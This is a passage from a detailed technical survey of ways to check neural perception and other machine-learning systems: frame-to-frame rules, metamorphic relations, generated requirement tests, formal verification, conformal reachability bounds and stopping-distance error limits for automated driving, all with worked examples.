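The widths show that the two "pedestrian" entries have different causes. In frame 2 the box is about as wide as before and covers nearly the same place, so the detector has given the same object a different label. In frame 4 the box is only half as wide and closely matches a separate pedestrian box that was numbered 3 in frame 3. The cyclist has disappeared from the list, and the tracker, the program that numbers objects from frame to frame, has given its number to that pedestrian. The alarm is therefore right that an error occurred but wrong about which one. Such rules depend on the tracker, and its mistakes can make a detector look inconsistent when it is not.

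The exchange would pass a rule from *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), a program that checks such formulas while the system runs. The rule requires an object's box to share at least 30% of its area with that object's box in the previous frame. The narrow box in frame 4 lies entirely inside the wide one from frame 3, so the overlap is 100%.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule for objects that disappear between frames. If the detector is confident about an object away from the edges of the image, and the object is missing from the next frame, then another object must be hiding it. They used this rule to check the human-assigned "largely occluded" labels in the KITTI tracking data and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. Checking one recording of 390 images took less than two seconds and found three inconsistent frames, each with a wrongly labelled car.

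Objects leave the camera's view all the time, and without the condition about edges, each departure would cause a false alarm. Low frame rates also cause false alarms. At 25 frames per second, a car 4.5 metres long that crosses the view at 10 metres per second moves 0.4 metres between frames, and its boxes overlap by about 90%. At two frames per second it moves five metres, so its boxes don't overlap and even a good detector breaks the 30% rule. Kang and colleagues did not apply their rule against flickering objects to one set of driving data because the dataset had only two frames per second.

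Checking short rules is usually fast enough. With ten objects in view, *PerceMon* took about half a millisecond per frame for each of two rules. But the time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule refers to at once, because the program has to try every combination of objects.

All these rules need a list of named objects from a detector. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate from images the margin by which each of a fixed set of basic conditions holds, for example how many metres a car has to spare before it is too close to a pedestrian. Joining two conditions with "and" takes the smaller margin, and joining them with "or" takes the larger. If every estimated margin is within half a metre of the truth, the result for any combination is too,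 because taking the smaller or larger value cannot increase the greatest error. A single statistical calibration therefore covers every rule that engineers build from these conditions, without a union bound. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer, 2026) also does without named quantities and evaluates the conditions on vectors that a trained model computes from the observations. The results agreed well with the true state of the scene in robot manipulation tasks, but engineers have to trust the vectors.

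The most dangerous error breaks none of the rules on detections. If the detector misses a person in every frame, or labels a child as a traffic cone throughout, nothing flickers, changes class or jumps. Comparing a camera with a laser scanner can reveal such an error if only one of them makes it, but not if fog obscures the view of both.

### Relations between inputs

Instead of waiting for the next frame, a tester can make a second input from the first and predict how the output should change. Software engineers call such a prediction a metamorphic relation. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, explain it with a program that looks for lesions in a medical image $I$. If someone adds an independent piece of image at the side to make a larger image $I'$, the program should still find everything it found before:

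$$\text{detect}(I)\subseteq\text{detect}(I').$$

Suppose the program finds three lesions in $I$ and only two of them in $I'$. At least one of the results is wrong, and we can tell without a doctor looking at either image. But if the program finds the same three lesions both times and overlooks a fourth, the relation holds despite the error.

Valle and colleagues tested networks that turn camera images and a spoken-style instruction into robot movements. Three of their relations require the path of the robot's hand to stay nearly the same, after replacing "pick" with "grab", adding an object far from the target, or changing the light slightly. Two require it to change. "Don't pick the apple" must produce a different path from "pick the apple", and if someone moves the apple by a distance $\|\Delta p\|$, the distance $d$ between the old and new paths must satisfy

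$$\alpha\,\|\Delta p\|\le d\le\beta\,\|\Delta p\|.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=2$, for instance, moving the apple by 10 centimetres must change the path by between 5 and 20 centimetres. A robot that never moves satisfies the first three relations and fails the other two. A robot that reaches 5 centimetres to the left of the apple when told to pick it, and stays still when told not to, satisfies all five.

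The robots do not move in exactly the same way twice, so the relations need a tolerance. A tolerance that is too small causes false alarms from harmless variation, and one that is too large lets real failures through. Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of tests on five networks and found that the relations exposed faults, such as clumsy paths, that checking only for task completion missed. They recommend using both checks. Relations can also be wrong. *AutoMT*, a 2025 system, uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, so three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule.

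The same idea works for masks, since a slightly noisier image of a street should produce nearly the same mask. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025) searched for the combinations of distortions that most degraded the masks. They reduced the mean intersection over union of a widely used segmentation network to 6.4%, with changes of roughly 6% of the brightness range per pixel. They measured this against hand-labelled masks, but comparing the network's masks before and after the change would need no labels.

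A network that fails under some distortion has not necessarily done anything wrong, because a strong enough distortion hides the street from everyone. Somebody has to decide how much a network should tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, let people decide. They measured the visible change between an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$ with an established score of image quality, VIF, which is 1 if nothing has been lost:

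$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the change is invisible or improves the image}\\1-\text{VIF}(x,x')&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

About 2,000 people then saw original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each image contained a car. The eight kinds of alteration included frost, blur and noise. For each kind, Hu and colleagues looked for the amount of change at which people became significantly less accurate, and the amount at which they began to give different answers than they had for the original images. For frost, these amounts were 0.84 and 0.91.

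Each threshold sets a requirement. For changes up to 0.84, a network must recognise cars in frosty images as accurately as in the originals. For changes up to 0.91, it must give the same answer as for the original image as often as it does when the image has hardly changed. Only the first requirement needs labelled images to check. None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence.

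Failing this check does not prove that a network is faulty. Noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a common classifier, by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with 95% confidence, the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero, and for ResNet50 the sum is 1.45. But a network that lost no accuracy would have an estimate near zero and would still fail about 95 times in 100. The check requires evidence that noise causes no loss, which is reasonable for a safety argument.

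The requirement on accuracy also has a gap. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier passes because it recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness. The requirement on unchanged answers rules out that classifier because it does not always give the same wrong answer, but a classifier that answers "car" to everything passes both requirements. The thresholds hold only for the kind of image that people saw. The frost limit was 0.61 for the small, blurry images in another collection, so using 0.84 there would penalise networks for failing on images that people cannot recognise either.

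### Tests generated from a requirement

Relations between inputs can show that a network is inconsistent, but not that it breaks a particular law or design rule. Showing that requires inputs to which the rule applies. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) starts from requirements such as "if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network must not accelerate". The second half is easy to check because acceleration is a single number that must not be positive. The first half has the grounding problem because nobody can define "in the same lane" in pixels.

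Mozumder and colleagues avoid this problem by generating images from the words. They break the condition into glossary terms, such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane", and a program labels every training image with the terms that apply to it. For driving scenes, the program derives the terms from a graph of the vehicles and lanes. For photographs, it asks a visual question-answering model yes-or-no questions. They then adapt Flux, an image generator, using the training images that meet the whole condition. Prompted with the condition, the adapted generator produces 1,000 new images. The network under test processes them, and any positive acceleration counts as a failure.

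The requirement is deliberately weaker than the Virginia traffic law it is based on. Ten metres is closer than any following distance the law allows, and the network only has to avoid accelerating, not brake. Any real violation of the requirement therefore also violates the law. But a network still passes if it speeds up 12 metres behind a car or keeps its speed three metres behind one.

The main study covered 19 requirements on three datasets: handwritten digits, faces, and street scenes from a driving simulator. Classifiers labeled 91.9% of the generated images as meeting their conditions. Tests failed for 17 of the 19 requirements, and the reported false positive rate was below 11.5% for each.

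Mozumder and colleagues calculate that rate as a share of all tests, not of the failed ones. One of the 17 requirements was that the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11.3% of its tests failed. People inspected 30 of these failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every image, so the network had been right not to accelerate. The false positive rate is therefore 11.3%, even though all the inspected failures were false. The generator had apparently not learned distances well. After the team removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that image did not meet the condition either, so the inspections found no real fault for this requirement.

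Another requirement, to slow down when a red or yellow light controls the lane, failed very often, and this time the images did show such a light. But many of the lights were far down the road, where a driver would not brake yet. The requirement was too broad, so Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting it to lights within a certain distance, such as 25 metres. The tests with faces give clearer evidence of faults, because the classifier missed glasses that are plainly visible.

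A fourth dataset, ImageNet, contains photographs of a thousand kinds of things and has four more requirements. One requires a network to label any animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. Three strong classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. All three failed on some images of a moth on a daisy, which they labeled as a daisy. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the classifier is for.

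Generated tests tend to miss situations that are absent from the training data. If no training image shows a motorcycle in the same lane, the network may not have learned to react to one, and the adapted generator is unlikely to produce one. Mistakes in the automatic labels also affect the generated tests, because the labels determine which images the generator learns from.

### Code and written answers

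The usual partial check for program code is a unit test, which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a sorting function might pass in the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass this test. Testing more inputs rules out more wrong programs, but a program can still fail on an input that nobody tried. If the same language model writes both the code and the tests, both can reflect the same misinterpretation of the task, so incorrect code can pass every test.

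Tests can also be too strict. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives language models real bug reports from software projects and runs tests on the models' fixes. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

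A test can reject a correct repair. Suppose a bug report calls for an error message when someone orders a negative quantity. The project's original repair displays "quantity must be positive", and the test checks for exactly these words. A repair that displays "quantity cannot be negative" would fail the test, even though it also fixes the bug. The benchmark's two problems can also make each other worse. A test that requires exact wording measures memory, because a model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce its wording and pass, while a model that solves the problem afresh has no way to determine the wording.

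Passing every test does not make a change good either. The change may be unreadable, duplicate existing code or alter things nobody asked for. A broader check is whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This is closer to what people want from code, but it lacks the main advantage of a unit test, which is that the result is the same whoever runs it. Two maintainers can disagree about a change, and a maintainer can overlook a bug.

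Ordinary text cannot be run like code, so evaluators often write a list of criteria and ask a person or another language model whether the text meets each one. For a set of medical instructions, the criteria might be that it states the highest daily dose and that it mentions alcohol. If the word "not" has dropped out of "do not drink alcohol", the text still meets the second criterion. "Tells the patient to avoid alcohol" is a better criterion, but a false statement about storing the medicine would still pass because no criterion covers storage. False alarms occur when a criterion requires something that a good text can leave out, or when the grader does not recognise that "two 500 mg tablets" and "1 g" are the same dose. A language model used as a grader may also have learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the text, in which case it marks the error as correct however carefully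 the criteria are worded.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof avoids most of these problems. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now language models, write mathematical statements and proofs. Its small core program checks each proof without sampling inputs, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. If Lean accepts a proof that a sorting function works for all lists, the proof covers every possible list. If Lean rejects the proof, that shows only that this proof has a gap, and the statement may still be true.

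What remains to be checked is whether the statement says what was meant. Suppose someone proves that a function $f$ returns a list in ascending order for every input list $l$:

$$\forall l,\;\text{Sorted}(f(l)).$$

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that $f(l)$ be in order. The statement must therefore also require that $f(l)$ contain the same numbers as $l$, each the same number of times. For every list of numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions, so together they are a complete specification.

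Other mistakes are harder to spot. A theorem about all inputs that are both above 5 and below 3 is true whatever its conclusion, because no such inputs exist. A proof can also depend on an axiom that someone has added, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

The definitions matter as well. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Suppose an engineer represents the fuel in a tank and the fuel needed for a flight as natural numbers, and wants to show that the aircraft never runs out:

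$$\text{fuel}-\text{needed}\ge 0.$$

Suppose the requirement that an aircraft carry enough fuel is written in Lean as $\text{fuel}-\text{needed}\ge 0$, with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean accepts a proof of this for every flight, including one that needs 500 litres and has 300 on board, because it computes 300 − 500 as 0. Writing the requirement as $\text{needed}\le\text{fuel}$ solves the problem. However long the proof is, a reviewer has to read only the requirement and the definitions behind it, but must know how Lean subtracts natural numbers to see that the first version is worthless.

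## Bounding every element of an output at once

A rule about masks or boxes applies to an output the network has already produced. Before deploying a system, engineers may also want to know what the network could produce if an image were a little darker, noisier or more blurred. They can try to compute the reachable set for all such images and compare the whole set with the requirement.

### Pushing a set of inputs through the layers

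The exact reachable set usually has far too many corners to store, so verification programs enclose it in a simpler shape after each layer. The simplest shape is a box, with one interval per neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use two neurons to show how loose this can be. Here is their example with a cut at zero added. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be anything from −1 to 1, and

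$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad z=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose the requirement is $z\le 2.5$. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and the interval for $z$ runs from 0 to 4, which is too wide to prove the requirement. In fact $z$ never exceeds 2, because $h_1$ only reaches 2 when both inputs are 1, and then $h_2$ is 0. The interval for $z$ is too wide because it is computed from separate intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$, which leave out this dependence between them.

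The error grows with depth. Without the cut at zero, this layer turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$, and applying it twice gives $(2x_1,2x_2)$. The true range therefore doubles every two layers, while the intervals double at every layer. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32, but the intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a similar effect in classifiers of handwritten digits when they replaced some tighter bounds with intervals. The limits on the outputs moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

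The tighter bounds come from a method called CROWN, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on the original inputs. If the input $y$ of a ReLU neuron ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, two straight lines enclose the neuron's output:

$$\lambda y\;\le\;\max(0,y)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

In the example, $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so $h_1\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1$ and $h_2\le\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1$. Adding these cancels $x_2$ and gives $z\le x_1+2\le 3$. This bound is tighter than 4, but still not tight enough.

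The remaining option is to split the problem into cases, as VeriStable does. If both neurons are on, $z=2x_1\le 2$. If only one is on, $z$ is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, which is also at most 2. If both are off, $z=0$, so the requirement holds in every case. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes this combination of bounding and splitting as complete, meaning it always ends with a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Bounding alone can end with "don't know", but the combination can take a very long time when there are many neurons.

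### How far the proofs reach

Developers of these programs compare them in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best entries have converged on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The networks in that track included collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, image classifiers with several million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), and image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. An additional track included a classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

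Verifiers can have bugs too. Among the other entries, NeuralSAT returned five results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and CORA returned two. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounds differently.

Almost all these problems have few outputs. An exception is a small object detector that takes a 52 × 52 pixel image and returns 125 × 13 × 13 = 21,125 numbers. The requirement is that at least one predicted box still detects the original object after the image changes slightly. This makes the output manageable, but the detector would pass even if it also reported ten objects that aren't there.

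A segmentation network needs a bound for every pixel. The CamVid network that Hashemi and colleagues study takes in about 2.1 million colour values (720 × 960 × 3) and produces 8.3 million logits. A linear upper bound on every logit in terms of every colour value would have 17 trillion coefficients and fill 69 terabytes. Processing the logits in batches saves memory but takes longer, and every undecided pixel may need its own search through cases. These searches also use memory. For one digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured about 1.5 gigabytes just for the slopes $\lambda$, which the program adjusts separately for each neuron and case.

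Hashemi and colleagues tried the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV on three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both verifiers ran out of memory on a machine with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and 512 gigabytes of main memory. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which presents the newest version of NNV, still describes exact verification of high-dimensional segmentation as out of reach. A proof that starts at a hidden layer is smaller, but someone then has to justify the set of activations it starts from.

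### A wildfire detector

A proof can be difficult even when the output is small. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified a single-output network from an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. Another network in the system first picks out suspicious spots. The verified network, which has 92,481 parameters, receives two successive crops of 25 by 25 pixels around each spot and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

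The first requirement is that a stronger fire must not lower the score. Let $b^{(1)}$ and $b^{(2)}$ be two real background images without a fire, and $t$ the pattern of a fire. Refaeli and colleagues add the fire to the later image and multiply its intensity by a factor $\alpha$ of up to 2:

$$f\bigl(b^{(1)},\,b^{(2)}+\alpha t\bigr)\;\ge\;f\bigl(b^{(1)},\,b^{(2)}+t\bigr)\qquad\text{for all }1\le\alpha\le 2.$$

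An extra layer in front of the network builds the image from a single number, $\alpha$, so the verifier, α,β-CROWN, has to cover only an interval of $\alpha$ values instead of a region of a 1,250-dimensional space. Serrano and colleagues used a similar trick for lane markings.

The other requirement concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over about 5 by 5 pixels in a way that varies between sensors. The score must stay at or above $\tau$ for every position of the fire within its pixel, every amount of blur that manufacturing can cause, and every intensity in the working range. Four numbers specify the fire's position, blur and intensity. The manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that verifiers cannot process, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the formula and placed that network in front of the detector.

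| Requirement | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fire, no lower score | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Detection despite blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The verifier settled every intensity problem within five minutes. For blur, it had a graphics processor and four hours per problem, but ran out of time on 62% of them. Proofs took 2.2 hours on average, compared with 44 seconds for counterexamples. The overall average is about 3.1 hours if each timeout counts as four hours. The study reports 36 minutes because it counts each timeout as zero seconds. Its description of the set-up mentions 1,698 blur problems, but the results add up to 2,011.

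The 877 counterexamples on intensity can include fires that the system still detects, because the requirement leaves no margin. A drop from 0.98 to 0.97 violates it even if the threshold is 0.5. The requirement also compares each score only with the score at $\alpha=1$, so a network can satisfy it even if the score rises and then falls part of the way back. The blur requirement is more relevant, because a counterexample to it is a fire that the system would miss. Refaeli and colleagues trace counterexamples to particular backgrounds and use them to improve the training data.

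Each proof holds for one background image, and the blur proofs hold for the imitation of the blur formula. The imitation's errors on test data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but proving that they are always this small remains future work.

### Sampling in place of a proof

The CamVid network has about 135 times as many parameters as the wildfire detector and millions of outputs. Hashemi and colleagues aim for a set that contains the network's output with high probability for a randomly drawn perturbed image, rather than one that covers every input. Their method treats the network as a black box.

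The first step is to choose an image and a range of changes to it, such as darkening some of its bright pixels partly or completely. The next is to draw 4,000 perturbed images at random from this range and run the network on each, which gives 4,000 vectors of 8.3 million logits each.

These vectors are too long for the next step, so they compress them by principal component analysis. This finds the direction $a$ (a vector of length 1) along which the sampled vectors $z_1,\dots,z_t$ vary most, by maximising

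$$\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}(a^\top z_j)^2 .$$

The procedure then removes that direction from the data and finds the next one. After $N$ rounds, $N$ numbers approximately describe each output, with $N$ far smaller than 8.3 million.

The compressed outputs are 4,000 points in a space with $N$ dimensions. Their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A "clipping block" replaces each new output with the nearest point in the hull. The network followed by this block is a simplified stand-in for the original network. Its outputs always lie in the hull, so its reachable set needs no further calculation. An earlier version of the method used a small trained network as the stand-in. A verifier had to compute that network's reachable set, and this failed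 when many pixels changed at once.

The stand-in differs from the real network because compression loses detail and new outputs can fall outside the hull. Hashemi and colleagues measure this difference on another 8,000 random images, derive a margin for each logit, and widen the hull by those margins. For example, if a single logit ranged from 2.0 to 3.5 in the first batch, clipping a new value of 3.7 to 3.5 leaves an error of 0.2. If the calibrated margin is 0.3, the final interval runs from 1.7 to 3.8.

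### One score for all the logits

The margins have to hold for 8.3 million logits at once. Calibrating each of them separately would bring back the union bound. Hashemi and colleagues avoid it by reducing each of the 8,000 error vectors to a single score. If $q_k$ is the error in logit $k$, $c_k$ is its average and $\tau_k$ is the largest deviation from that average in samples drawn beforehand, the score is

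$$R=\max_k\frac{|q_k-c_k|}{\tau_k}.$$

For three logits with deviations of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25 and scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the ratios are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1.5. Now choose some limit $R^*$. The largest ratio is at most $R^*$ exactly when all of them are, so

$$R\le R^*\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |q_k-c_k|\le\tau_kR^*\ \text{ for every }k.$$

"Every logit stays within its margin" is therefore a single event for each image. Its probability can be estimated by counting the images where it happens, without adding up probabilities for separate logits, however the errors in different pixels are related. The drawback is that the worst logit sets the limit for all the others. With $R^*=1.5$, the margins in the example are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.75, and the last is three times the deviation that occurred.

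Conformal inference determines the limit. Sort the 8,000 scores and use the second largest as $R^*$. We want at least 99.9% of all possible perturbed images to score no higher than this, a share known as the coverage. Consider the 0.1% of images with the highest scores. On average, eight of the 8,000 samples will come from this group. If at least two do, then $R^*$ is one of their scores and the coverage is at least 99.9%. The limit is too low only if none or one of the samples comes from the group, which has probability

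$$0.999^{8000}+8000\times0.001\times0.999^{7999}\approx0.0003+0.0027=0.003.$$

With 99.7% confidence, the calibration samples produced a limit with a coverage of at least 99.9%. The coverage is the probability that the limit holds for the next perturbed image, while the confidence accounts for the chance that the 8,000 samples were unrepresentative.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels or logits, so it would be the same for an output with three elements. With 9,230 samples, the confidence rises to 99.9%. Tumlin and colleagues used this many samples for a small object detector, and checking each of three requirements took about two minutes.

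Hashemi and colleagues applied their method to four networks.

| Images | Parameters | Output | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 × 1 | 0.999 | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (retina scans) | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 × 1 | 0.999 | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 × 12 | 0.999 | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 65.9 million | 256 × 512 × 19 | 0.99 | 3.5 min |

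The Cityscapes run was fast because it used only 921 calibration samples and skipped the hull, applying the score directly to the logits. Each time is for one image and one range of perturbations, so the method suits analysis before deployment rather than monitoring in a moving car.

To measure how loose the bounds are, Hashemi and colleagues ran the CamVid network on a million perturbed versions of one image, with about 6% of the pixels darkened. The observed values covered 53% of the computed intervals' total width, and about three outputs in a million fell outside. That is far below the guaranteed limit of one in a thousand, partly because an output whose error exceeds its margin often still falls inside the widened hull.

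### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

The final set gives an interval for every logit, and a program uses these intervals to label each pixel. It finds the class whose interval has the highest lower bound and checks whether that bound is above the upper bounds of all the other classes. If it is, that class has the highest logit everywhere in the set. The program then labels the pixel robust if the network also chose this class for the original image, and non-robust if it chose a different one. Otherwise, more than one class could have the highest logit, and the program labels the pixel unknown.

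Take a pixel that the network originally labelled as road.

| Road | Pavement | Person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | −1.0 to 0.4 | robust |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 2.4 | −1.0 to 0.4 | unknown |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.2 to 4.0 | non-robust |

An unknown pixel is not necessarily unstable. Suppose the road logit varies from 2 to 4 and the pavement logit is always 1 lower. The pixel is always classified as road, but it is marked unknown because the two intervals, 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, overlap. The hull contains the relationship between the two logits, but the program discards it when it extracts a separate interval for each.

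The share of robust pixels summarises the result for an image but, like other averages, it does not show whether the remaining pixels form a block.

### Randomized smoothing

Fischer and colleagues' certificates for masks, which ran into the union bound, answer a different question. Their method, randomized smoothing, replaces the network with a smoothed version that gives each pixel the label found in at least a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies, where $\tau$ is above one half. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the scales or the alarm threshold above.) If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed label cannot change for any image within the distance

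$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in all colour values. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, $r$ is about 0.17. The method abstains on pixels for which no label is frequent enough.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 Cityscapes images. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing left 7% of the pixels without a certificate, and the conformal method left 0.06%. At a radius of 0.82, smoothing left 39% and the conformal method left 0.08%. A refinement of smoothing left 5% at the smaller radius and 28% at the larger one.

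Much of the gap in the conformal method's favour comes from its weaker guarantee. Smoothing's guarantee covers every image within the radius, including any that an attacker designs, but it applies only to the smoothed network. The conformal guarantee has the advantage of applying to the original network, but it covers only perturbations drawn at random. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a random perturbation of length 0.82 changes each value by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. With changes this small, it is not surprising that the masks stay the same.

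An attacker would make a change of the same total size in the direction to which the network is most sensitive. If a quantity depends linearly on the image, this change affects it about $\sqrt{6.3\text{ million}}\approx2{,}500$ times as much as a typical random change does. A few thousand random samples have practically no chance of including a change with close to that effect.

### What the samples leave out

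Rare outputs can be missing from the set even without an attacker. Suppose a logit stays near zero for almost all perturbations but jumps to 100 for one in 100,000. There is a 92% chance that 8,000 samples all miss the jump. If they all miss it, the resulting set contains only values near zero, and the guarantee of 99.9% coverage is still correct. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes more generally that a conformal set can lie far from parts of the full reachable set. Tumlin and colleagues' program reports the same verdict, "UNSAT", whether it has proved a requirement or only checked it against a sampled set, so an assurance case has to record which it did.

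The probability of failure can also be bounded with certainty, at least for small problems. Boetius and colleagues split the set of inputs into parts and try to prove each part safe or unsafe. If the safe parts have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of failure must lie between 1% and 3%, and further splitting narrows the range. They solved problems for collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, in 21 seconds on average, but splitting becomes impractical when thousands of pixels can change independently.

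Even a bound that is certain depends on the chosen distribution of inputs. Hashemi and colleagues draw their perturbations uniformly, but real fog, dirt and low sun don't follow a uniform distribution. They suggest a variant of conformal inference that tolerates some difference between the two distributions but widens the margins, and leave it for future work. The result also holds only around the chosen image, so checking the next frame of the same video would take another 18 minutes.

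Robust pixels can also be wrong. If the network labels a person as road in the original image and in all the perturbed ones, every pixel of that person counts as robust. A network that labels everything as road would score 100% on every image. Engineers can use labelled images to find such errors and could then report how many pixels are both robust and correct, but they would again need someone to supply the correct labels.

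## Checking the behaviour of the whole system instead

It is easy to say that the car should stop before it hits something, even though nobody can define a correct street mask in terms of pixels. The stopping requirement concerns distance and speed, so it is as simple to check as the drone's altitude limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* expresses such requirements as a set of unsafe states that the vehicle must never enter, for example every state in which the distance to the obstacle is zero and the speed is not zero. A perception error is then acceptable if it never leads to an unsafe state, however many pixels are wrong.

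Engineers still have to work out which errors those are. For braking, they can do this with school physics. But in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, people who develop driving systems named breaking requirements down as one of their difficulties.

### From a stopping distance to an error limit

A car at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses this formula to limit a car's speed ahead of a red light. Under full braking at 7.93 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs $400/15.86=25.2$ metres to stop.

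Suppose a network estimates the distance to a stationary car from 20 camera images per second. The controller applies full brakes, and keeps them on, once the estimate is 30 metres or less. The car covers one metre between images, so braking can start a metre late. If the estimates are $e$ metres too long, the car stops in time as long as

$$30-e-1\ge 25.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\le 3.8.$$

Estimates that are too short make the car stop early. If the car must also stop no more than 10 metres before the obstacle, then $30-e-25.2\le 10$, so $e\ge-5.2$. The requirement on the car becomes a limit on the error in one estimated quantity, and this limit matters only near the braking point. At a true distance of 80 metres, an error of 10 metres in either direction does not affect when the car brakes.

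These limits hold for one car, speed, road and controller. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance is 40 metres and the car crashes even with perfect estimates. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that whether a perception error is critical depends on the driving function that uses the result. The limits therefore have to be recalculated when the planner changes.

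Errors can also cause a crash by lasting too long. With perfect estimates, the car has at most 4.8 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.24 seconds, so losing the obstacle for five images at the wrong moment causes a crash. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception data for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected.

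A crash is not always evidence of a perception error, though. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) excludes frontal collisions in which the need to brake arose less than $v/(6\,\text{m/s}^2)+0.4$ seconds before contact, or 3.7 seconds at 20 m/s. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on its test routes, so the paper also counts the times the car should have braked and didn't.

A complete vehicle faces many hazards besides a stationary car. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) start from a hazard analysis and look for the sequences of perception errors that could cause each hazard. For a car waiting to turn left, the hazard is starting the turn when an oncoming car is too close. The perception system could cause this by missing the oncoming car for several frames or misjudging its speed. An error pattern to limit might be "misses a vehicle within 20 metres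 in at least 30% of the images".

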